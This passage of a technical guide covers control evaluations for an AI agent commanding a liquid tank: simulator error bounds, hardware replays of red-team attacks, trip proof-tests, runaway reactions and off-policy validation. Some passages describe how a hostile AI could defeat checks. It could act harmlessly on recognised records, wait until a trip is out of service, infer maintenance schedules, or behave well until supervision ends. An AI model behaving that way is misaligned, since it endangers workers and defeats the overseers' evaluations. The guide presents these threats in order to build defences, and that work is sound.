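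### Searching for the worst errors

Engineers can also search for the places where a simulator is most wrong. Dann and colleagues prove that the most one-step error any policy can accumulate limits, up to a constant, how wrong the simulator's forecast can be. Engineers can search for that policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the one-step error as the reward. They then collect more data where the policy goes, correct the simulator and search again.

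The method was tested on five simulated control tasks. The starting data under-represented the difficult regions, such as those where a robot's foot hits the ground. Compared with ordinary fitting to the starting data, the method reduced the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A reader of a validation report that listed only the average would have chosen the simulator that was less accurate in the difficult region.

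They also trained control policies entirely inside the learned simulators and then ran them in the original environment. Policies trained in simulators built with their method came close to the best possible score on four tasks, but those trained in a simulator built by a standard method failed on three of the four.

The "real" environment in these experiments was another simulator. This matters for a control evaluation because the search has to observe how the real system responds in the states it explores, and running it on a tank of hazardous liquid would be too dangerous. The search could use a hardware rig or a more detailed simulator instead, but it would then find only the differences between that substitute and the simpler simulator, and would miss any errors the two share.

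Dann and colleagues also point out that some errors don't matter. For example, a simulator that leaves out the static on a background television is a poor copy of the room but can still predict every policy's score perfectly. For the tank, engineers can likewise ignore a wrong air temperature if it doesn't affect the liquid, the agent or the safeguards.

### Small errors that accumulate

Total variation distance works well for occasional faults, such as a frozen sensor, but badly for a simulator that is always slightly off. If a simulator with no randomness predicts a level of 3.005 m and the real level is 3.006 m, the predicted and real next states never match. The distance is then 1, its maximum, even though the error is only 1 mm.

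For a deterministic model, the evaluator should instead follow the error in metres. Let $\delta$ be the largest new error in one step and $L$ the factor by which a step multiplies the error already present. The error after $t$ steps, $E_t$, then obeys

$$E_{t+1} \le L\,E_t + \delta$$

Starting from no error, this adds up over $H$ steps to at most

$$E_H \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

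The table gives the result for a new error of 1 mm a step over 200 steps.

| What each step does to earlier error | $L$ | Largest error after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 2% | 0.98 | 0.05 m |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 | 0.2 m |
| Magnifies it by 2% | 1.02 | 2.6 m |

In a tank with pumped flows, earlier error neither grows nor shrinks, so the total is 0.2 m, which is the full distance between the trip and the rim. If the trip is out of service and a simulated run peaks at 3.8 m, the evaluator can't rule out that the real tank would have overflowed. An error of 1 mm a second corresponds to a 20 per cent error in the pump flow. If engineers know the flow to within 2 per cent, the total falls to 20 mm, and the evaluator can count the same run as safe.

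Gravity drainage shrinks any error in the level, because a higher level drives more liquid out, but the effect is small. In the earlier example, with an outflow of 0.02 cubic metres a second at 3.0 m, the error shrinks by only about 0.03 per cent a second. After 200 seconds the total error is still about 0.19 m.

Runaway processes magnify simulator errors. In some chemical reactors, for instance, extra heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. If the tank contained such a process, a simulator that was accurate to within a millimetre at each step could be wrong by more than half the tank's height after 200 steps. A simulator ten times as accurate could still be wrong by 0.26 m.

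Running the simulator for only a few steps at a time can limit the total error. The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that some researchers keep runs in a learned simulator to fewer than ten steps for this reason. If each step adds 1 mm of error and magnifies the existing error by 2 per cent, the total after ten steps is only about 11 mm. An evaluator can simulate part of an attack this way by starting from a measured state of the plant, but a 200-second attack doesn't fit into one short run.

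A working trip has a similar effect, because it responds to the real level in the tank, not the simulated one. If the simulated level is 0.15 m too low when the real level reaches 3.8 m, the real trip still acts. If the inlet valve then takes 10 seconds to close, only the error added in those 10 seconds affects the simulated rise above the trip. With the error growing by 1 mm a second, that is 10 mm. A claim that rests on the trip can therefore hold with a much less accurate simulator than a claim about how long a reviewer has.

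### Limits that depend on the state and the command

A single figure for the simulator's error has to cover the worst state the attack could reach. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) calculates such a figure for the gap between a model and a real system, along with a minimum probability that the figure holds. One of its examples compares a four-legged robot with a very simple model of a moving vehicle.

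A simulation-gap function sets a separate limit for each state and command:

$$|\hat f(x,u) - f(x,u)| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the next state that a simple model predicts from state $x$ after command $u$, $\hat f(x,u)$ is the next state in a more detailed simulator, and $\gamma(x,u)$ is the limit.

For the tank, suppose the simple model's error at full flow is at most 0.1 mm a second below 3.7 m and at most 1 mm a second above it. Filling from 3.0 to 3.7 m takes 140 seconds and adds at most 14 mm of error. The next 20 seconds, up to the trip, add at most 20 mm, for a total of 34 mm. An evaluator who applied the bound of 1 mm a second throughout would have to allow for 160 mm.

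*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) introduced these functions to design controllers. It treats the detailed simulator as the simple model plus an unknown disturbance no larger than $\gamma$, then designs a controller that works under any such disturbance. A control evaluation can use the same idea but let the red team choose the disturbance. If no attack overflows the tank even when the disturbance raises the level by the full allowance at every step, the result also holds for any system that stays within the allowance.

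### Sampling and the smoothness assumption

Nobody can compare two models in every state, so engineers compare them at sample points. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, choose the points so that every pair of state and command lies within a set distance of a sample point. They run both models for one step from each point, record the difference, and train a neural network whose output at each point is at least as large as the difference recorded there. They then add an allowance for the states and commands between the points.

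The allowance depends on a smoothness assumption, which limits how quickly the difference can change between nearby states. Suppose engineers compare two tank models at full flow, at fill levels 0.1 m apart, so no level is more than 0.05 m from a sample. If the models differ by at most 1 mm at the sampled levels, and the difference can change by at most 4 mm per metre of level, they differ by at most 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 mm at any level.

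The assumption fails when equipment switches on or off. Suppose the pump stops at 3.80 m in one model and 3.83 m in the other. The models agree perfectly at 3.75 m, where the pump is on in both, and at 3.85 m, where it is off in both, but between 3.80 and 3.83 m their predictions differ by 5 mm a second. Sangeerth and Jagtap suggest estimating the smoothness from the collected data, but an estimate from samples at 3.75 and 3.85 m would also miss the jump. Trips, valves and alarms all switch, so an evaluator should place extra samples close to every switching point.

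The two case studies used a wheeled robot and a pendulum. A controller designed on the simple model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, while one that allowed for the model's error reached the target. Collecting the data and training the network for the robot took about a day and a half, even though the model had only two position variables and two commands. Halving the distance between samples in these four dimensions multiplies their number by 16, and a whole plant has many more dimensions, so covering one this way would be impractical. The method is more realistic for a single tank or valve.

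### Forty-four collisions in a thousand runs

The 2024 and 2025 methods treat the detailed simulator as deterministic. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) tests the controller that the 2024 method produced for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in Gazebo, a robot simulator with random variation. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

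They then repeated each one-step comparison 1,000 times, averaged the results, and added an allowance for chance error in the average. A controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, its collision rate from that starting point in Gazebo is below about 0.3 per cent.

The theory behind the new controller gives a weaker guarantee than these runs suggest. It limits only the gap in the average next state, but harm happens in individual runs. If the average level stays at 3.8 m but individual runs vary by 0.3 m, some of them overflow. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the average path, and plan to extend it to the actual path.

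The paper reports 95.95 per cent confidence in its limit on the average gap, which doesn't mean that 95.95 per cent of runs will be safe. The figure comes from adding up the chances that each of six estimates is too far off, 4.05 per cent in total, and subtracting the sum from 100. The proof also deals with chance error in only one state and for one command at a time. A hostile agent can choose among all states and commands and may find a pair where the estimate is far off by chance, so a control evaluation would need a guarantee that covers every sampled pair at once, which takes more repetitions of each.

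The published limit is also very loose. It allows a position error of about 0.112 m per 0.01-second step, although the robot can travel at most 0.01 m in that time. If errors of that size accumulated, they would exceed the 4 m width of the robot's arena in 36 steps.

A more important limitation for a plant is that the 2026 paper measures only the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measurements against the real world to future work. An evaluator who uses the method has to add the gap between the detailed simulator and the real equipment. If a simple tank model is within 0.5 mm per step of a detailed simulator, and the detailed simulator is within 1 mm per step of the real tank, the simple model is within 1.5 mm per step of the real tank. Over 200 steps, the error could add up to 0.3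 m, with two-thirds of that coming from the gap that the method doesn't measure.

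## Confirming results on hardware and deciding on deployment

Engineers can measure the gap between a detailed simulator and the plant only on the plant's own equipment, where they can't let an attack succeed. But they can test most of an attack without carrying out its last step. For example, an overflow attack on the tank works only if the controller accepts the commands, the pump delivers the expected flow, and the trip fails to act in time. Engineers can check each of these conditions without spilling anything.

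### Replaying an attack without the harm

The least risky check is to replay the red team's commands with the power to the pumps and valves switched off. The controllers run as usual, but nothing moves. Someone should lock the power switches off by hand, because an attack might undo a software setting. The replay shows which commands the controllers accept and how long each takes to reach the output that drives the pump. For example, it would reveal a control loop, missing from the simulator, that resets the pump after two seconds.

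With the power off, the level stays at 3.0 m, so a controller that responds to a rising level won't respond. Engineers can send it the simulated level in place of the sensor's signal. Some controllers also won't start a motor if its status signal shows no power. An evaluator who didn't know this might record the attack as blocked when it would have worked with the power on.

The next step is to restore the power and run the attack with water in the tank. Testing with water can give a misleading result if the outcome depends on the liquid's density. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and convert it to a height. Suppose the stored liquid is three-quarters as dense as water and the sensor is calibrated for water. In the test, the sensor reads correctly and the trip acts at 3.8 m. With the real liquid, the sensor reads only 3.0 m when the tank is full to the rim,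 so the trip never acts. A full tank of water also weighs 40 tonnes, compared with 30 for the real liquid, so an engineer should first confirm that the tank can carry it.

Even with water, engineers should stop the run before the harm endpoint. Suppose an attack overflows the simulated tank at 4.0 m when the trip is out of service. Engineers can run the attack on the real tank from 3.0 to 3.7 m, which takes 140 seconds in the simulator, and then cut the power. If the real tank takes 143 seconds, the simulated level rises about 2 per cent too fast, and the last 0.3 m should take about 61 seconds on the real tank instead of the simulator's 60. This calculation is reasonable only if no equipment switches on or off between 3.7 and 4.0 m.

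If the trip's setting is adjustable, engineers can lower it to 3.3 m for the day and run the whole attack against a working trip. If the trip fails, they have 140 seconds to stop the pump. The run tests the sensor, wiring and actuator together, but not the sensor's accuracy at 3.8 m. Afterward, someone has to confirm that the setting is back at 3.8 m.

Testers need a way to stop the equipment that doesn't depend on the agent's software. Singh and colleagues point out that a software stop isn't independent if it has to wait in the same blocked message queue as other commands. When a test moves to hardware, they recommend deliberately sending old and delayed commands and recording how the safety relay responds. Testers should also check that a restart doesn't restore the agent's authority without anyone noticing.

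An attack that works 20 per cent of the time will fail in four replays out of five, so a single failed replay doesn't show that the attack can't work on the plant. Engineers should therefore compare the flows, delays and outcome with those in the simulation. They should also replay a few attacks that failed in the simulator, since some may get further on the plant.

### Proof-testing the trip

In a proof test, technicians deliberately trigger the trip to check whether it still works. In a full test, they raise the liquid to the sensor and check that the resulting signal stops the pump. Sometimes they inject an electrical signal instead, which tests everything except the sensor.

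Tests at one plant can't establish a low failure rate quickly. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about 300 successful tests to show that a trip fails on fewer than 1 per cent of demands, which would take 25 years of monthly tests. Records of the same device at other plants can supply the remaining evidence if those plants use it in similar conditions.

Frequent testing shortens the time a failure stays hidden. With monthly instead of yearly tests, the level switch in the earlier example would be dead 0.08 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. But a test can disable the trip, as happened at Buncefield. If technicians left the switch disabled after 1 test in 500, and nobody noticed until the next test, it would be out of action for a further 0.2 per cent of the time, however often they tested. Having a second person check the switch after each test would then help more than moving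 from monthly to weekly tests.

### Why a small vessel may not run away

A small-scale test can make an attack that depends on a chemical reaction look harmless. A runaway reaction begins when the mixture produces heat faster than the vessel can lose it. According to the Joint Research Centre, heat removal rises linearly with temperature, while heat production rises exponentially.

The size of the vessel matters because the whole volume produces heat but only the surface loses it. In HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns that cooling may become inadequate as the scale increases. For a cube with sides of length $L$, the ratio of surface to volume is

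$$\frac{6L^2}{L^3} = \frac{6}{L}$$

A cube one tenth the size therefore has ten times the surface per unit of volume.

Suppose each square metre of wall removes 300 watts for every degree the mixture is hotter than the coolant. The mixture produces 20 kilowatts of heat per cubic metre at the coolant's temperature, and this doubles with every 10-degree rise.

| | Cube with 10 cm sides | Cube with 1 m sides |
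|---|---|---|
| Surface per cubic metre of mixture | 60 m² | 6 m² |
| Heat removed per cubic metre, for each degree above the coolant | 18 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Outcome | Settles about 1.2 degrees above the coolant | Runs away |

At every temperature, the mixture in the large cube produces more heat than the walls remove. At 14 degrees above the coolant, for example, it produces 53 kilowatts per cubic metre and the walls remove 25. An evaluator who ran the attack only in the small cube would see the temperature rise by about a degree and might conclude that the attack is harmless.

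T2 Laboratories, a chemical company in Florida, scaled its process directly from a 1-litre reactor to one of about 9,500 litres (2,500 gallons), according to ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023). If the two reactors had the same shape, the large one had about a twenty-first of the surface area per litre. In December 2007 the reaction in one batch ran out of control, probably because the cooling failed, and the explosion killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) lists process design and scale-up among its key issues.

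Engineers can study a runaway on a small scale if the test vessel loses very little heat. HSE describes using such vessels, called adiabatic calorimeters, to mimic plant conditions during a runaway. The calorimeters measure how quickly the mixture gives off heat and gas, and how long the runaway takes to reach its fastest point. That time is especially useful in a control evaluation because it indicates how long a reviewer or a trip has to act.

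The calorimeter tests should cover departures from the recipe, since a hostile agent has no reason to follow it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's case study *How to Prevent Runaway Reactions* (1999) describes a 1997 explosion at Georgia-Pacific Resins in Ohio. An operator had put all the raw materials and the catalyst into an 8,000-gallon reactor at once, against procedure, and then heated the mixture. Tests of the normal recipe alone would not have shown how fast that mixture could react.

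Laboratory work can still leave a runaway reaction unexplained. In an incident that the University of Michigan (2021) describes, investigators believed that about 30 per cent of one ingredient had built up unreacted while the batch was too cold, but laboratory studies and computer simulations indicated that this might not have been enough to cause the runaway. An evaluator who relies on a simulated reactor should therefore leave a wide margin between the hottest simulated run and the temperature at which the reaction would run away.

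### Testing a new policy on an old policy's records

If a plant already has a safe controller, records of that controller at work are another source of evidence. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for deciding whether to replace one control policy with another that was trained in a simulator. The method uses only records of the old policy running on the real system, so the new policy doesn't act during the test.

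Dejavu reweights the records to estimate what the new policy would have done. Suppose that in a certain state the old policy chooses a high pump setting 10 per cent of the time, and the new one would choose it 20 per cent of the time. Each recorded use of the high setting then counts double, and each use of the low setting counts 80/90, or 0.89. The importance weight of action $a$ in state $s$ is

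$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy takes the action. The weight of a run up to step $t$, written $\rho_{0:t}$, is the product of the weights of its steps.

If the high setting causes an alarm 5 per cent of the time and the low setting 1 per cent, the old policy's alarm rate is 1.4 per cent. Reweighting the records gives 0.1 × 2 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.89 × 1 = 1.8 per cent, which is the rate the new policy would have.

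This calculation doesn't use the simulator. The plant responds to a command in the same way whichever policy sent it, so the plant's behaviour cancels out of the ratio. A poor simulator therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it does increase the data needed, because it tends to produce new policies that are unsafe or only just safe, and those that are only just safe need many records to pass. Halving the distance between a policy's true cost and the acceptable limit roughly doubles the number of runs required, or quadruples it if the weighted costs vary a lot.

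For each recorded run, Dejavu adds up the weighted costs:

$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(\rho_{0:t},\, \rho_{\max})\, c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, such as 1 for an alarm, and $H$ is the number of recorded steps. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count less, while $\rho_{\max}$ is a cap on the weight. From $n$ runs, the method calculates an upper limit $U_n$ on the average of $X$. It deploys the new policy if

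$$U_n + c_{>H} \le \ell$$

where $c_{>H}$ is an allowance for costs after the last recorded step and $\ell$ is the highest acceptable average cost.

The upper limit comes from imagining a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, run by run, that the average cost is below some value. If the average equals that value, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. Once the gambler reaches 20, the evaluator can rule the value out with 95 per cent confidence. The 5 per cent covers the whole sequence of bets, so the evaluator can check after every batch of records and stop as soon as the policy passes. Dejavu also divides a fixed total risk among successive tests. In the experiments, this was meant to keep the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy below 10 per cent, however many times the policy changed.

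### The assumptions behind Dejavu

The guarantee requires that the first policy is safe, that the cost of a step has a known maximum, and that nobody uses the test records to train or choose the new policy. The runs must also be independent, start from the same range of conditions, and come from a plant that doesn't change. The weight of a run must never exceed the cap, so the old policy must have some chance of taking any action that the new one might take.

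The cap is the hardest condition to meet because the weights multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a run, the weight after 50 steps is

$$1.1^{50} \approx 117$$

After 200 steps, the length of the overflow attack, it is about 190 million.

When the weights are large, a record of no harm under the old policy is only weak evidence that the new policy is safe. The new policy's harm rate can be up to $\rho_{\max}$ times the old policy's. If the old policy causes no harm in 300 runs, its harm rate is below about 1 per cent. The new policy's rate is then below about 2.7 per cent if $\rho_{\max}$ is 2.7, but if $\rho_{\max}$ is 117, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and doesn't limit the rate.

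Tangri and Calliess capped the weights at about 2.7 in their experiments. At a ratio of 1.1 a step, a run's weight passes the cap on the eleventh step. Capping makes the new policy look better than it is, so the guarantee strictly holds only if no weight exceeds the cap. Some weights did exceed it in all three tasks, where the average weight should have been 1 but was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 after capping.

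These conditions can suit a small update to a trusted controller, but they fit a hostile agent badly. If the old policy never runs the pump at full flow into a nearly full tank, the weight for that action has a zero in the denominator, and the records contain no evidence about what would follow. Any change to a conventional controller that always gives the same command in the same state causes this problem. Human operators vary more, but nobody knows the exact probabilities of their actions.

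A hostile AI could also defeat the test. The evaluator has to find out how likely the new policy is to take each recorded action. An AI that recognises old records could respond harmlessly to them and act differently in the plant, or it could wait for a situation the records don't contain.

The experiments used simulated production environments for all three tasks, two with robots and one with a four-by-four grid of icy tiles. In the robot tasks, the "production" version was the same kind of simulation with different settings, such as actuators 10 to 30 per cent stronger. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its allowance and scored higher than the other methods that stayed safe. The two robot tasks used an average of 8.65 million and 9.57 million production steps. At one step a second, collecting that much data from the tank would take 100 to 111 days.

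### When the claim rests on an independent trip

An independent trip lets the evaluator replace the claim "the AI behaves" with "the trip works". If an attack can cause harm only by getting past the trip, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attack reaches the trip}) \times P(\text{trip fails when reached})$$

If attacks reach the trip in 20 per cent of runs and the trip fails on 1 per cent of demands, the harm rate is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

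The result now depends much less on the simulator. If simulator error added 20 percentage points to the share of attacks that reach the trip, as in the earlier calculation with 200 steps, the harm rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Even if every attack reached the trip, the rate would be only 1 per cent.

However, the 1 per cent has to be the failure rate during an attack, which can be much higher than the average in the maintenance records. If the AI can wait until the trip is out of service, the trip fails during every attack and the harm rate goes back up towards 20 per cent. Even if the AI finds the trip out of service in only 10 per cent of deployments, the harm rate is 0.2 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 2.2 per cent.

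Hiding the maintenance schedule from the agent helps, but the agent may be able to infer it from work orders or missing test signals. It is safer to wire the equipment so that disabling the trip also disconnects the agent from the pump.

The plant should also suspend the agent whenever the trip acts, until people have found out why. Otherwise the agent could keep trying, and a 0.2 per cent chance of harm per attempt becomes a 63 per cent chance of harm at least once over 500 independent attempts.

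A trip can pass every proof test and still be wrong for the hazard. In 2024 a runaway reaction at a food-colouring plant in Kentucky killed two workers. The Chemical Safety Board found that the reactor's pressure relief system was unsuited to such a reaction, according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026). At Georgia-Pacific, a high-temperature alarm sounded and the operator turned off the steam, but the reactor exploded shortly afterwards. A trip that cut off the steam at the same temperature would probably have failed too, because by then the reaction was producing its own heat. EPA adds that some runaway reactions raise the pressure too quickly for any vent of a practical size to relieve it, so the plant has to prevent or inhibit the reaction instead.

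### Deciding what the agent may do

The plant's managers should set an acceptable harm rate before they see the results. The evaluator can then report the estimated harm rate as a range. The low end counts only attacks that the physical checks support, and the high end also allows for chance, simulator error and states that nobody has checked.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole range is below the acceptable rate, and the physical checks agree with the simulator | Deploy, with supervision at first |
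| The rate is too high because of commands that the agent can do without | Restrict the agent's authority |
| The rate is too high because of commands that the work requires | Add an independent trip designed for that harm |
| The acceptable rate lies inside the range | Collect data on the largest source of uncertainty |

Restrictions and new trips change the system under test, so the red team needs another chance to attack it before deployment.

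Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.5 per cent and the estimated range is 0.3 to 3 per cent. The range is that wide mostly because nobody knows how long the trip valve takes to close. More red-team runs would barely narrow it, so the engineers should time the valve. If they have to wait six months for a shutdown to do that, the managers can restrict the agent in the meantime. For example, a fitting in the pipe could limit the flow to 0.01 cubic metres a second. The level would then take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) to rise from 3.0 m to the rim, which leaves plenty of time for a reviewer who needs four minutes. Filling the tank would take five times as long, so the managers have to weigh the slower filling against the value of using the agent.

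Singh and colleagues place a supervised field trial after the hardware tests, with the system's authority restricted. The trial records real interventions and incidents, including how quickly people respond. Good behaviour during the trial is weak evidence that the system isn't hostile, because a hostile system could wait until the supervision ends before causing harm. Managers should therefore base the decision to lift restrictions on how well the safeguards performed, for instance whether reviewers caught planted harmful commands in time.

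### When to evaluate again

An approval should list the changes that would end it.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new pump, valve or pipe | Flows and response times | Measurements, then the attacks |
| A larger batch or a new recipe | Cooling and trip design | Calorimeter tests and the design check |
| The digital twin drifts from the plant | The simulator's error limits | Calibration, then the attacks |
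| A new AI model, or new tools for the old one | The red team's attack policies | The red-team exercise |
| The trip acts, fails a test or loses its independence | The trip's failure rate | The proof test and a search for the cause |

A small change to the plant can remove a safety margin. If a new pump delivers 0.06 cubic metres a second instead of 0.05, the time to fill from the trip level to the rim falls from 40 seconds to 33. A valve that takes 36 seconds to close would always prevent an overflow with the old pump but might not with the new one.

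A process needs to be checked again when it changes, even if it has a long record of safe operation. T2 had completed 41 batches when it increased the batch size by a third, and ioMosaic reports unexpected temperature rises in subsequent runs. HSE advises companies to consider the effect of scale when they increase the quantities in an existing process, as well as when they move from the laboratory to production.

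Twin drift is easier to miss because nobody decides to make the change. Singh and colleagues warn that a twin can look current while its data sources, sampling rate, calibration or authority to send commands have changed. The evaluator can set a numerical trigger for measurable drift. If the result allowed for a 2 per cent error in pump flow and a monthly comparison finds 3 per cent, the approval should lapse until someone recalculates the harm rate. Finding a change in the twin's data sources or authority requires a separate check of its settings.

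The measurements of the tank and the valve stay valid when the AI model changes, so the evaluator can reuse the simulator and go straight to red-teaming. Replaying the old attacks is a quick first check on whether the safeguards still work. The red team also needs time to search for new attacks, because the new model may find one the previous model could not.
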